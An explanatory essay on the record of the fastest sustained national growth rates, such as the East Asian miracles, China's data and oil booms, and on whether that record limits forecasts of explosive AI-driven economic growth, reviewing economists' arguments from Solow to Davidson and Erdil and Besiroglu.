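# The fastest sustained national growth rates as a ceiling on growth from AI

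## The record since 1800: which economies grew fastest, and for how long

Some economists and AI researchers expect artificial intelligence to raise growth in world output to 30% a year or more. Others doubt it, partly because no large economy has kept up growth much above 10% a year for decades, and the ones that came close were poorer countries catching up with richer ones. The two camps disagree about how far that record applies to an economy in which machines do most of the work.

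Growth here means the yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, after adjusting for inflation. Growth per person is lower than total growth whenever the population is rising. If output grows 9% a year and population 2%, output per person grows about 7%. Writers on growth records often switch between the two measures without saying so, and the difference can be two or three percentage points in a country with a young, fast-growing population.

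Gross world product (GWP), the total output of all countries, has grown by a little over 3% a year since 2000. Explosive growth means GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times that rate.

The frontier is the country or countries with the highest technology and income per person, and economists usually use the United States to represent it. Catch-up growth is the growth a country behind the frontier gets by adopting technology and building capital that richer countries already have. A growth miracle is a decade or more of very fast growth in one country. An outside view is a forecast that starts from how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out, before looking at the details of the case itself. Sceptics of explosive growth take an outside view, with the growth miracles as their reference class.

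Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. An economy growing at a rate g multiplies its output by (1 + g)^T over T years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Output doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, in about 10 years at 7%, in 7.3 years at 10% and in 2.6 years at 30%. Because growth compounds, a decade at 30% multiplies output by almost 14, compared with 2.6 for a decade at 10%.

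### How the record rose

Britain, the first country to industrialize, took 58 years from 1780 to double its output per person, a growth rate of about 1.2% a year. The United States took 47 years from 1839 (1.5% a year), and Japan took 34 years from 1885 (2.1%). Doubling times fell sharply after the Second World War. South Korea took 11 years from 1966, and China took 10 years from 1977 (about 7% a year).

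Those starting dates were chosen with hindsight, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the trend is clear. Each country started later than the one before and had more to copy, which explains most of the trend.

The fastest growth rate of a large economy rose about sevenfold between the early nineteenth century and the 1960s, but has risen only slightly or not at all since. Japan's output per person grew by about 9% a year in the 1960s, enough to double in eight years. In China's best decade, 2001 to 2011, output per person grew by about 10% a year on official figures, and somewhat more slowly than Japan's on lower estimates.

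### How long the fast runs lasted

In 2008 the Growth Commission, a panel made up mostly of political and business leaders from developing countries, identified 13 economies whose total output had grown by an average of 7% or more a year for at least 25 years since 1950: Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. Nine are in East or Southeast Asia. The economist Michael Spence, who chaired the commission, had earlier counted 11 in an essay for the Hoover Institution, leaving out Brazil and Japan. He admitted that the cutoffs were arbitrary but thought others gave a similar picture. He noted that sustained growth at this pace began only after the Second World War, and he ruled out anything like it for advanced economies.

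To estimate the odds that a period of fast growth will continue, we need data on all such periods, including those in which growth faded. Pritchett and Summers collected them in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), arguing against forecasts that China and India would keep growing at the rates of the 2000s.

They took the dates of episodes from earlier work by Pritchett and other colleagues. A statistical procedure picks the years that best divide a country's record of output per person into stretches of steady growth, each at least eight years long. A filter then discards breaks where the growth rate changed too little. The first break in a country's record counts only if the growth rate changed by at least two percentage points. After that, a change in the same direction as the last one must be at least one point, and a reversal must be at least three.

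This method gave 28 episodes of growth above 6% a year per person, against a world average of about 2%. The median length was nine years, but the method cannot detect episodes shorter than eight years, and seven of the 28 were still running when the data ended in 2010. Of the 21 episodes that had ended, 19 were followed by slower growth. The exceptions were South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991, where growth sped up. Median growth after an episode was 2.1% a year, about the world average.

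The four best-known miracles did better than that:

- Japan grew 8.99% a year per person from 1959 to 1970, and 3.40% in the episode after.
- South Korea grew 6.27% from 1962 to 1982 and 8.40% from 1982 to 1991, then 4.42%.
- Taiwan grew 6.77% for 32 years, from 1962 to 1994, then 3.48%.
- China grew 7.61% from 1977 to 1991 and 8.63% from 1991 to 2010, where the data stop.

In the data, only Taiwan and South Korea came near China's 33 years of growth above 6%. None of the 28 episodes reached 10% growth per person. The fastest was an eight-year run in Trinidad and Tobago, at 9.80%.

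This pattern is called regression to the mean. More ordinary results tend to follow extreme ones, because part of what made them extreme was temporary. Pritchett and Summers measured its strength by using each country's growth in one decade to predict its growth in the next. A coefficient of 1 would mean that a country keeps its whole lead over the average, and a coefficient of 0 that it keeps none. For the five pairs of neighbouring decades between 1950 and 2010, they found coefficients between 0.21 and 0.38. With a coefficient of 0.3, a country that grew 8% a year while the world averaged 2% would be expected to keep 1.8 points of its six-point lead and grow 3.8% a year in the next decade. This prediction is imprecise, since past growth accounted for only 6% to 13% of the differences in growth between countries a decade later. Growth in the 1970s had no relationship with growth in the 2000s.

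Pritchett and Summers tested whether growth lasts longer in large countries, and whether booms last longer than slumps, since either could make China an exception. Leaving China and India out of the sample, they found that growth persisted less in large countries than in small ones. Booms did outlast slumps, with an average coefficient of 0.44 against 0.07, but even the higher figure implied only about 5% annual growth for China over the following decade. Their explanation for why growth slows was "Mainly, because that is what rapid growth does." This is an outside-view forecast, based on past cases with no account of the mechanism, so it is only as good as the match between those cases and the new one.

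Growth at the frontier, by contrast, has stayed close to the average for so long that it has little room to regress to the mean. Pritchett and Summers give the example of Denmark, where someone in 1910 who knew only the country's income per person and its growth rate of 1.9% a year could have projected its income per person in 2010 to within about 1%. The record growth rate rose because countries behind the frontier learned to catch up faster, while the leaders kept growing at much the same pace.

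### What "near 10%" means

Whether a country "grew at 10%" depends heavily on the length of the period. The table gives the best single year, best ten years and best thirty years for the four main cases.

| Total GDP growth, % a year | Best year | Best 10-year average | Best 30-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13.1 (1960) | 10.4 (1959–69) | 7.6 (1950–80) |
| South Korea | 15.0 (1973) | 11.0 (1968–78) | 9.6 (1965–95) |
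| Taiwan | 14.3 (1976) | 11.6 (1963–73) | 9.7 (1958–88) |
| China from 1978, official figures | 15.2 (1984) | 10.7 (2001–11) | 10.3 (1981–2011) |
| China from 1978, lower estimate | 11.6 (1978) | 8.9 (2001–11) | 7.2 (1981–2011) |

The first three rows come from the Penn World Table, an academic database of national accounts, through FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The series are *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Japan* and its equivalents for the Republic of Korea and Taiwan. All the figures are for total growth, so they overstate growth per person in countries with rising populations. Japan's 10.4% for 1959–69 corresponds to roughly 9% per person.

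These are also the most favourable periods to pick. Even so, only the official Chinese figures reach 10% a year over thirty years, and none of the four economies reached 16% in any year. Taiwan's output grew sixteenfold in the thirty years to 1988, and South Korea's grew almost as much in the thirty years to 1995. An economy growing at 30% a year would grow sixteenfold in under eleven years.

### Oil, war and other exceptions

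Some economies have grown faster than this. *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences* (Werker, 2012) lists every country whose total output grew by an average of 10% or more a year over at least eight years between 1960 and 2010. There were 33, and no country did so twice. Seventeen of the 33 episodes were driven at least partly by exports of natural resources, and nine by recovery from conflict. A few, such as Angola's, had both causes.

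The longest runs after China's were in Botswana (28 years), Oman (26) and Equatorial Guinea (21). All three had small populations; Botswana had diamonds and the other two had oil. The list omits Taiwan because Werker used World Bank data, which don't cover it. It also omits South Korea, although newer data show growth of 11% a year there for 1968–78, so revisions to old national accounts can change which countries qualify.

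Oil can produce enormous growth rates because GDP includes the market value of the oil as soon as a company pumps it. In a small country, one new field may be worth more than everything else the population makes. Guyana, with about 800,000 people, started production at the end of 2019. Its economy grew by more than 30% in four of the next five years, and by more than 60% in 2022. So at least one country has grown at the rate that defines explosive growth. But foreign companies brought the capital and know-how to Guyana, and foreign customers bought the oil. The world as a whole has no outside source of capital, know-how or customers. Such booms also don't last. Equatorial Guinea's economy has shrunk in most years since about 2013, as its oil fields ran down. Pritchett and Summers left that country out of their calculations because it is so small and so often an extreme outlier.

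Recovery from war is different because the people and their skills are still there, or come back, and output returns to a level the country had already reached. Bosnia, Lebanon, Liberia and Rwanda are on Werker's list for this reason. Other disasters can also be followed by fast recoveries, as in China. On the lower estimate of Chinese growth, output fell by a quarter between 1958 and 1961, during the Great Leap Forward and its famine, then rose by 14.6% in 1963 and 13.9% in 1964, and no year since has been faster. The table therefore starts China in 1978.

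Taiwan is a recent case that fits neither group. It is now a rich economy, with a GDP per person of $39,477 in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026). Its GDP grew by 8.68% that year, and by 12.65% in the last quarter compared with a year earlier (Trading Economics, *Taiwan GDP Annual Growth Rate*). That is impressive for such a rich economy, but it is only one year of growth, and it came from foreign demand for technology goods, above all the chips that AI runs on.

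### China's figures, and its growth now

China matters most to the record because it is the largest of the growth miracles and, on official figures, the fastest over thirty years, but its numbers are also the least reliable. Official figures show output growing about nineteenfold between 1981 and 2011. The lower estimate in the table, which comes from a 2021 edition of the Penn World Table in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for China*, shows it growing eightfold. The gap was about three percentage points a year over those three decades, and it was just as wide between 2013 and 2019, when official growth averaged 6.9% and the lower estimate 3.7%. For the years after 2019, the official and Penn World Table figures nearly agree. The newer edition in FRED's current series shows growth of 4.7% a year up to 2023, compared with an official 4.8%.

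If the lower estimate is right, China grew more slowly over its best thirty years than South Korea or Taiwan did over theirs, and no large economy has averaged 10% annual growth for that long. If the official figures are right, China is the only large economy that has, and it exceeded 10% by a few tenths of a point. Both sets of figures are consistent with the claim that large economies do not grow much faster than 10% a year for decades.

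How accurate Pritchett and Summers's forecasts look also depends on the data. Their equation predicted that China's GDP per person would grow 5.0% a year from 2013 to 2023. Officially, it grew about 5.7% a year, closer to their forecast than to the 9.7% of the 2000s. They had also warned that fast growth often ends in a sudden drop, but official figures show a gradual slowdown, with total GDP growth falling from 10.6% in 2010 to 7.8% in 2013 and 6.1% in 2019.

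China's output in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.5% higher than a year earlier, and growth over the first nine months was 4.6%, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Li's *China's GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year* (2026) reports that the government had aimed for 4.5% to 5%, and that investment in fixed assets such as buildings and machinery had fallen by 7.2%. Because the population is now shrinking, output per person is growing slightly faster than total output, the reverse of the usual pattern. At 4.6% a year, China's economy would take about 15 years to double, compared with seven at the officially reported rate for 1981–2011.

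## Explaining the miracles: why catch-up growth is fast and then slows

### Diminishing returns to capital

The standard explanation of why fast growth fades goes back to the American economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). His model economy makes a single good from labor and capital (machines, buildings, roads) and saves a fixed fraction of its output to build more capital. Write k for capital per worker, f(k) for output per worker, s for the fraction saved and n for the growth rate of the labor force. Each year, capital per worker changes by

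s × f(k) − n × k

The first term is the new capital that saving pays for. The second is the capital needed to give each new worker as much capital as existing workers have.

Solow assumed diminishing returns, meaning that each extra machine per worker adds less output than the last. When capital is scarce, savings exceed the investment needed to equip new workers, so capital and output grow faster than the labor force. As capital per worker rises, the investment needed to equip new workers rises in proportion, but output per worker, and with it savings, rises more and more slowly. Eventually savings only just cover the needed investment, and from then on total output grows only as fast as the labor force. A country that saves more ends up richer but doesn't grow faster in the long run (IMF profile of Solow, 2011).

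Paul Krugman, in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), gave a numerical example of how growth slows as capital accumulates. Suppose each worker has $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year, the population is constant, and the country invests 20% of output. If new capital earns 40%, the first year's investment of $2,000 per worker adds $800 of output, which is 8% growth. By the time each worker has $20,000 of equipment, output has risen only to $14,000 and the return on new capital has dropped to perhaps 30% or 25%, so the same investment rate gives growth of 6% or 5%.

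For output per worker to keep growing, technology has to improve. A common way to write this is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K capital, L labor and A technology. In growth rates, written g, this becomes the growth-accounting formula:

g(Y) = g(A) + α × g(K) + (1 − α) × g(L)

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, typically between 0.3 and 0.5. The term g(A) is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output obtained from a given amount of capital and labor. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they measure the other terms and treat the remaining growth as TFP growth. That remainder also includes better management, moves of workers into more productive jobs, and measurement errors. Solow applied this method to the United States in 1957 and, according to Krugman, credited technology with 80% of the long-run rise in income per person.

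### Accumulation or productivity?

In the early 1990s most economists believed that productivity had grown extraordinarily fast in East Asia. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Alwyn Young (1994) checked this for Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. He re-estimated the inputs to production from censuses and national accounts, sorting workers by sex, age and education so that better-paid kinds of labor counted for more.

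The inputs had grown enormously. In Singapore the share of workers with at least a secondary education rose from 16% in 1966 to 66% in 1990, and investment rose from 11% of GDP in 1960 to 47% in 1984. South Korea's investment rate rose from about 5% in the early 1950s to nearly 40% in 1991.

In Taiwan's non-agricultural economy, for example, output grew 9.1% a year between 1966 and 1990, capital 12.3%, and quality-adjusted labor 5.1%. Labor received 71% of income and capital 29%. Capital therefore contributed 0.29 × 12.3, or 3.6 points, and labor contributed 0.71 × 5.1, also 3.6 points. TFP growth accounted for the remaining 1.9 points.

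| Young's estimates, % a year, 1966–90 | Hong Kong (to 1991) | Singapore | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Output per worker | 4.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| TFP (South Korea and Taiwan without agriculture) | 2.3 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

For comparison, Young cited TFP growth of 4.1% a year in Japan from 1952 to 1973, 3.7% in Germany from 1950 to 1973 and 2.0% in Brazil from 1950 to 1980. By that standard, the four economies had ordinary productivity growth, while Japan's was exceptional. The journal version, Young (1995), again gave accumulation the fundamental role in their growth. The National Interest's *Is Asia's High Growth Era Over?* gives slightly different figures for TFP growth, with about zero for Singapore, 1.7% for South Korea and 2.1% for Taiwan.

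Estimates of TFP growth depend heavily on what counts as capital. Earlier researchers had put South Korea's TFP growth at about 4% a year in the 1960s and early 1970s. In one of those studies, land and farm inventories made up 68% of the capital stock in 1959. The quantity of land hardly changes, so total capital seemed to grow slowly, and much of the growth in output was attributed to TFP instead. Young left out agriculture, which removed most of the land, and his estimate of TFP growth was lower.

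Krugman compared the East Asian economies with the Soviet Union of the 1950s, which had also grown by moving people into work and investing a large share of its output. He wrote that Singapore's miracle came from "perspiration rather than inspiration." The employed share of its population had risen from 27% to 51% and could not double again. He expected growth across the region to slow, and thought that 7% a year was more realistic for China up to 2010 than 10%. China's official growth rate stayed at about 10%, though the lower estimate of its growth for 1981–2011 is close to Krugman's 7%.

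Park and Lau (2015) call this the accumulationist view and contrast it with the view that East Asia succeeded by assimilating foreign technology. Crafts (1999) surveyed the research in *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis* and reached a conclusion closer to the accumulationist view, finding unusually high investment, a favorable age structure and generally disappointing TFP growth.

The main reply estimated TFP growth from prices instead of quantities. If a country piles up capital without improving its technology, the return on capital should fall. All output is paid to somebody, so TFP growth should also equal α times the growth of the return on capital plus (1 − α) times the growth of wages. Hsieh (2002) made this calculation in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* and found that the return on capital in Singapore had stayed constant, despite the rapid accumulation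 in the national accounts. His estimates of TFP growth were higher than the quantity-based ones by more than two points a year for Singapore and one point for Taiwan, but about the same for South Korea and Hong Kong.

Fernald (2003) traced about two-thirds of the discrepancy for Singapore to different estimates of payments to capital. He linked this difference to large business profits and government-directed credit. The estimate of zero for Singapore, the most striking in the debate, is therefore also the least certain. Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, also objected to the language of sacrifice, because much of the extra labor came from a change in the population's age structure.

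Part of the disagreement arises because growth accounting credits the output of new machines to capital, even when better technology made them worth buying. Zhu (2024), in *China's Productivity Challenge*, simulated China's growth between 1990 and 2007 without TFP growth. TFP had grown 4.5% a year, but removing that growth cut GDP growth by six percentage points, from 9.5% to 3.5%. Holding the investment rate at its 1990 level cut GDP growth by only one percentage point.

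Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2026), in *The Neoclassical Growth of China*, use a version of the formula that allows for this. It counts only growth in the ratio of capital to output as capital's contribution, and multiplies TFP growth by 1/(1 − α). With α at 0.5, China's TFP growth of 3.05% a year accounts for 6.1 of the 7.7 points of annual growth per person from 1978 to 2023, or about 80%. The ordinary formula would give 40%. The same adjustment to Young's figures for Taiwan raises TFP's contribution from 1.9 to 2.7 points of the 4.5% growth in output per worker. So technology could have driven much of the growth even where TFP estimates are low, as long as investment was responding to it.

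### China on its neighbors' path

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues compare the miracles starting from the year each economy reached Japan's 1950 income per person, which was 1961 for Taiwan, 1972 for South Korea and 1995 for China. Almost thirty years after their starting points, China, Japan and Taiwan had nearly the same income per person, and South Korea's was somewhat higher. China reached that level with lower TFP and more investment. It did less well than the others relative to the United States, because the frontier had advanced by the time it started.

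They use the Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans model to explain these paths. It is similar to Solow's model, except that households look ahead and choose how much to save. One country is at the frontier, where technology grows at a constant rate, and the other adopts technology from the first. The model leaves out trade, banking and industrial policy.

The September 2023 version, Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2023), described China's catch-up in technology with three parameters:

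- The starting level was 0.03, meaning 3% of American technology.
- The upper bound was 0.22, the fraction that China would approach but never pass.
- The speed was 0.08, the share of the remaining gap to the upper bound that closes each year.

They measured the gap in logarithms, so it reflects the ratio of technology levels. If x is China's technology divided by its upper bound, then ln x this year equals 0.92 times ln x last year, and the gap halves about every eight years. Technology here multiplies the effectiveness of workers, so with α at 0.5, TFP is its square root, and the path runs from 17% of American TFP to 47%. They estimated the bound and the speed by fitting the curve to China's record between 1995 and 2019. They interpret the bound as a measure of institutional quality, but it could reflect education or how well an economy allocates its resources.

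The 2026 version drops this fitted curve from its main projection. It uses measured TFP up to 2023, then assumes China will follow the average path of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan at the same stage. Under that assumption, China's TFP rises only from 44% to 45% of the American level by 2046 and stays there. Income per person, which was 30% of the American level in 2023, reaches about 38% around 2100. The 2023 version projected about 41% around 2050.

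The projected year when total output starts growing faster in the United States than in China has also moved from 2043 to 2034. By then growth would be about 1.5% a year in China and 1.6% in the United States. China's growth is now 4.6%, so it would have to fall by about three percentage points in eight years.

Much of this forecast depends on which stage of its neighbors' growth China is matched to. Matching by income puts China near the end of its catch-up. If one instead matches by TFP relative to the United States, China in 2023 was only where its neighbors were at the start of their catch-up, and following them from there would take its income per person to 75% of the American level by 2100. In another variant, China's TFP heads toward 70% of the American level, the average for its neighbors. Its income per person then reaches 72% of the American level by 2100, and it grows faster than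 the United States until 2055. China's growth slows in every variant, but one can't tell from the model how soon or at what level of income.

### A worked illustration of a closing gap

The arithmetic of catch-up is easier to see in a made-up case. Suppose a country has one tenth of frontier income per person, the frontier grows 2% a year, and the country closes 3% of the logarithmic gap each year. The gap is ln(frontier income ÷ own income), which starts at ln 10, or 2.30. With continuous growth, the country's growth rate is

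2% + 3% × gap

| Years since start | Income, % of frontier | Logarithmic gap | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.30 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 28 | 1.26 | 5.8 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.69 | 4.1 |

This country's growth more than halves only because there is less technology left to adopt. It still adopts the same share of what remains each year. Actual growth miracles were less smooth, and South Korea's growth even sped up after twenty years.

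To start at 30% growth, this country would have to close about 12% of the gap a year, four times the assumed speed. The gap would shrink so quickly that growth would fall below 20% within four years. A country at the frontier has no gap to close, so it gets no growth from catching up.

### What limited the miracles

The productivity gap that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could close turned out to be smaller than their measured gap with the United States. Japan's total factor productivity peaked relative to the American level in 1991 and has since slipped to 55% of it. South Korea's stopped catching up at a little under two-thirds. Taiwan's got furthest, to 81%, but seems to have stalled as well.

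**The speed of adopting technology.** *Growing and Slowing Down Like China* (Zilibotti, 2017) separates imitation, which draws on the frontier's technology, from innovation, which builds on the country's own. Copying technology equal to 1% of the frontier's level raises a country's own level by 10% if it is at a tenth of the frontier, but by only 2% if it is halfway there. As a country runs out of simpler technologies to copy, its growth has to come from innovation, which needs different institutions, such as ones that make it easier for new firms to enter. Growth has slowed in many countries at about 25% to 30% of the frontier.

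Policy can also change how fast a country grows at a given distance from the frontier. Zhu points to the end of collective farming in China, which some villagers began in secret in 1978. Agricultural TFP grew 5.6% a year over the next six years. Between 2000 and 2005, lower barriers to trade within China added about two percentage points a year to productivity growth, and easier migration added about one. Since 2007 China's TFP has grown only about 1% a year, which Zhu blames largely on a return to central direction. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues see this slowdown as the normal East Asian pattern. Both explanations may be partly right, but only Zhu's implies that China has much hope of speeding up again through reform.

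**Saving rates.** A country can raise investment from 10% of output to 40% only once. Krugman thought a rate of 70% would be ridiculous, and China's experience suggests that returns become low well before that. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fixed investment in their model at 44% of output, China's rate in 2009, the model produced higher income than China achieved. Some of the officially reported investment may never have happened, and much of the rest went into housing and infrastructure with low returns.

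Rising employment relative to population accounted for 2.6 percentage points of Singapore's yearly growth in output per person over 24 years, and about one point in each of the other three economies Young studied. China now faces the reverse, as the United Nations projects that its population will eventually shrink by 1.7% a year. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues calculate that, if capital per worker and the employed share of the population stay constant, TFP would have to grow 1.7% a year to keep total output level, and 4.7% a year for output to grow 3%. They say AI and automation might make such a rate conceivable, but they see little support for it in the historical record. In all the economies in that record, machines needed workers to run them, which is also why adding machines alone ran into diminishing returns.

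## 2021 to 2024: the ceiling argument is stated and answered

One of the clearest statements of the case against 30% growth came from someone who rejected it. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined whether explosive growth was plausible before 2100. His employer, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, wanted to know if economics gave it a reason to dismiss forecasts of very powerful AI. Among the objections he listed was that China never sustained more than 10% growth even while catching up, so 30% is out of the question. Spelled out, the argument is:

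1. No large economy has sustained growth much above 10% a year.
2. Growth far above anything on record is very improbable.
3. Explosive growth would be three times the record, and for the whole world at once.
4. So explosive growth is very improbable.

A stronger form goes further:

5. The record-holders were copying technology that richer countries had already invented, and inventing is slower than copying.
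6. The world as a whole has nobody to copy from.
7. So the limit for the frontier, and for the world once it has caught up, lies below 10%.

The first premise is true only with the words "large" and "sustained". In an appendix, Davidson puts it more bluntly, saying that no country has ever grown faster than 10%. That is false, since Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all did so in their best years, and oil pushed Guyana's growth past 30%. The second premise is the one people dispute. The fifth is plausible as long as people do the inventing.

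### Who argues from the miracles

The sceptics made little use of the growth miracles. Davidson's example of someone who gives explosive growth almost no chance is the economist Bryan Caplan. In 2016 Caplan reviewed Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* for Econlib. Hanson imagined an economy run by computer copies of human brains, with output doubling every month. Caplan thought this had a "near-zero prior probability", because almost all fantastic claims are false and because zoning, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would get in the way. He would be amazed if such an economy doubled the world's growth rate. Doubling it would mean growth of 6% or 7% a year, which is less than Taiwan sustained for thirty years, but Caplan didn't mention Taiwan or China.

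Samuel Hammond comes closest to the stronger form in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He objects that China's 10% was growth "from a much lower base", and compares growth to accelerating in a car, where a person can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically for a while, but struggles to imagine growth ever staying at 30%. He doesn't say that the limit for frontier economies is below 10%.

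Others leave out the growth miracles and cite only frontier economies, where growth per person has stayed near 2% a year. In a 2023 essay, Ramani and Wang point out that trend growth in these economies has never exceeded 3%, despite steam engines, electricity and computers. They take this as a baseline that only strong evidence should overturn. Will Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, also argues from the lack of precedent, and from how slowly businesses adopt new technology. Electricity took about 50 years to displace steam power. The economist Tyler Cowen told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that explosive growth is very hard to get "for any reason, AI or not."

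Davidson also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. The organizers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and nothing older, and hadn't asked about AI.

Growth of 30% a year looks more remote when compared with frontier economies than with the growth miracles, because it is at least ten times the frontier's usual rate but only three times China's. The frontier comparison also avoids the complication that the miracle economies were catching up. But its force depends on AI being like electricity or computers, which changed what workers did without replacing them.

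### Growth has left its range before

Davidson first replies that the same reasoning would have failed in the past. In the estimates he uses, growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. An economist in 1750 who ruled out growth above the observed range would have been wrong about modern growth rates.

This shows that the second premise can fail, but it is weaker support for 30% by 2100. Davidson concedes that a tenfold rise by then would be faster than any in history. Anyone since 5000 BCE who predicted that growth would not rise tenfold within eighty years would have been right. He answers that the intervals over which growth rises tenfold have been shrinking, from thousands of years to hundreds. But that trend rests on only two intervals, and the data for the first are very poor. He accepts that growth may have been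 roughly constant until 1600, which would leave only one acceleration. Models that extrapolate the long-run trend also tend to imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year. Correcting for this delayed the predicted explosive growth by about 40 years.

Davidson's second reply cites China as a precedent, arguing that large economies have already grown at 10%, "admittedly via catch up growth", and that 30% is only three times as fast. He adds that people manage businesses that grow 30% a year, that individuals adapt easily to such increases in wealth, and that bacteria can double every ten minutes. The business example is weak for the same reason as the Guyana example, because a fast-growing firm can draw workers and supplies from a much larger economy, which the world as a whole can't do. He put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at under 50%,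 but admitted that he had spent very little time on the question.

The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. He agreed that growth had accelerated enormously, since if incomes had grown at modern rates before 1870, people a few centuries earlier would have been too poor to stay alive. But he thought Davidson was wrong to measure the acceleration as a ratio, because the ratio depends on the starting rate. If growth started at 0.3%, it rose tenfold. If it started at 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, so a further hundredfold rise, to 300%, would have a precedent. If it started at zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case growth rose by about three percentage points, and nobody has seen the rise of nearly 30 points needed to reach 30%.

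Jones then estimated that if 30% annual growth lasted 25 years, income per person would be about 1,000 times higher (about 700 times at exactly 30%). He puts American income today at about 100 times bare survival level, so the world would have to repeat all the economic progress in history several times over within a generation. Most of that progress came as new equipment, such as aircraft in place of horses, and owners of the old equipment tend to resist replacing it. Most people still live in countries that haven't managed to use the technology that already exists.

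In his answer, Davidson imagined two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise can't be ruled out. The other replies that the ratio is unreliable, that the evidence supports only an increase of 0.3 points, and that 3% growth would be crazy, since the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist was proved right three hundred years later. Davidson agreed that ratios are sensitive to the ancient figures and said he was less inclined to rely on ratios. He suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which would exclude starting points near zero. He thought the example was enough to stop people dismissing 30% growth out of hand, but "far from" proof that it was possible.

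He also disputed that a huge rise in income needs a whole new physical world. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which would take 18 years at about 30% annual growth and need no new inventions beyond the AI itself. But much of what $1 million buys today is other people's time and well-placed land. AI might supply the labor, but it can't create more of the land.

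### The miracles as a precedent

In 2023 the magazine *Asterisk* published *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. They assumed AI that could do most or all human work, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate, sustained for at least ten years. That is about 20% a year, which is lower than Davidson's rate but has to last. Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

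Besiroglu cited the double-digit growth of China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as a reason not to start from a very low probability. Clancy granted that such cases made another acceleration somewhat more likely, but said that nobody attributes them to "a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy." If he is right, they are poor evidence for or against fast growth from AI, because none of them involved such an influx.

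The growth miracles had a milder version of such an influx, in the growing and better-educated workforces that Young measured. But a workforce can grow this way only for so long, and a government can't speed it up much by spending more.

### Labor that investment can buy

Davidson's main argument is that AI could remove this limit by making labor an accumulable input, meaning one that grows when people invest more output in it. Machines are already accumulable. In his account, workers were too until about 1880. More food allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. Then families in richer countries began having fewer children, and extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. If AI can do everything a worker does, investment can buy more labor again, and the feedback restarts with computers and robots in place of children.

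The feedback speeds up because of increasing returns to scale. Doubling all factories and workers should double output, because one could build an exact copy of each factory. The copies can use the same ideas, since using an idea doesn't use it up. If the larger economy also produces more ideas, output more than doubles.

New ideas do get harder to find, so the gain from extra research might be too small to matter. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how large it must be. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable inputs rise by 1%, with technology unchanged. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if

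β + r > 1

Estimates for the United States put r at about 0.32, so β must exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. β would be 1 if every physical input could be copied, and lower if land or energy were scarce. In today's economy, capital is the main input that can be accumulated. If β equals capital's share of income, 0.3 to 0.5, then r + β is less than 1, which is consistent with the absence of any acceleration at the frontier.

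Hammond expects r to fall toward zero as the number of AI researchers multiplies, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Nobody has observed a research effort growing that fast, so Erdil and Besiroglu apply the estimate of 0.32 well outside the conditions it came from.

Other sceptics accept the feedback but doubt that AI will take over every task. In Clancy's example, innovation requires many tasks, machines take over 1% of them each year, and the people they replace move to the rest. If each remaining task also becomes 1% harder every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. He thinks the twentieth century looked much like this.

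Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output could rise if some tasks always needed people. Suppose f is the share of tasks that still do, and machines do the rest in unlimited quantity. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well plentiful automated work can stand in for scarce human work. If it can't at all, σ is 0 and the gain is just 1/f, from moving everyone to the remaining tasks. With f at 10% and σ at 0.5, output rises 100-fold. On assumptions they consider pessimistic, with f at 25% and σ at one third, it rises eightfold. An eightfold increase is enough for about eight years of 30% growth, if automation happens that quickly. Spread over 50 years, it adds only about 4% a year.

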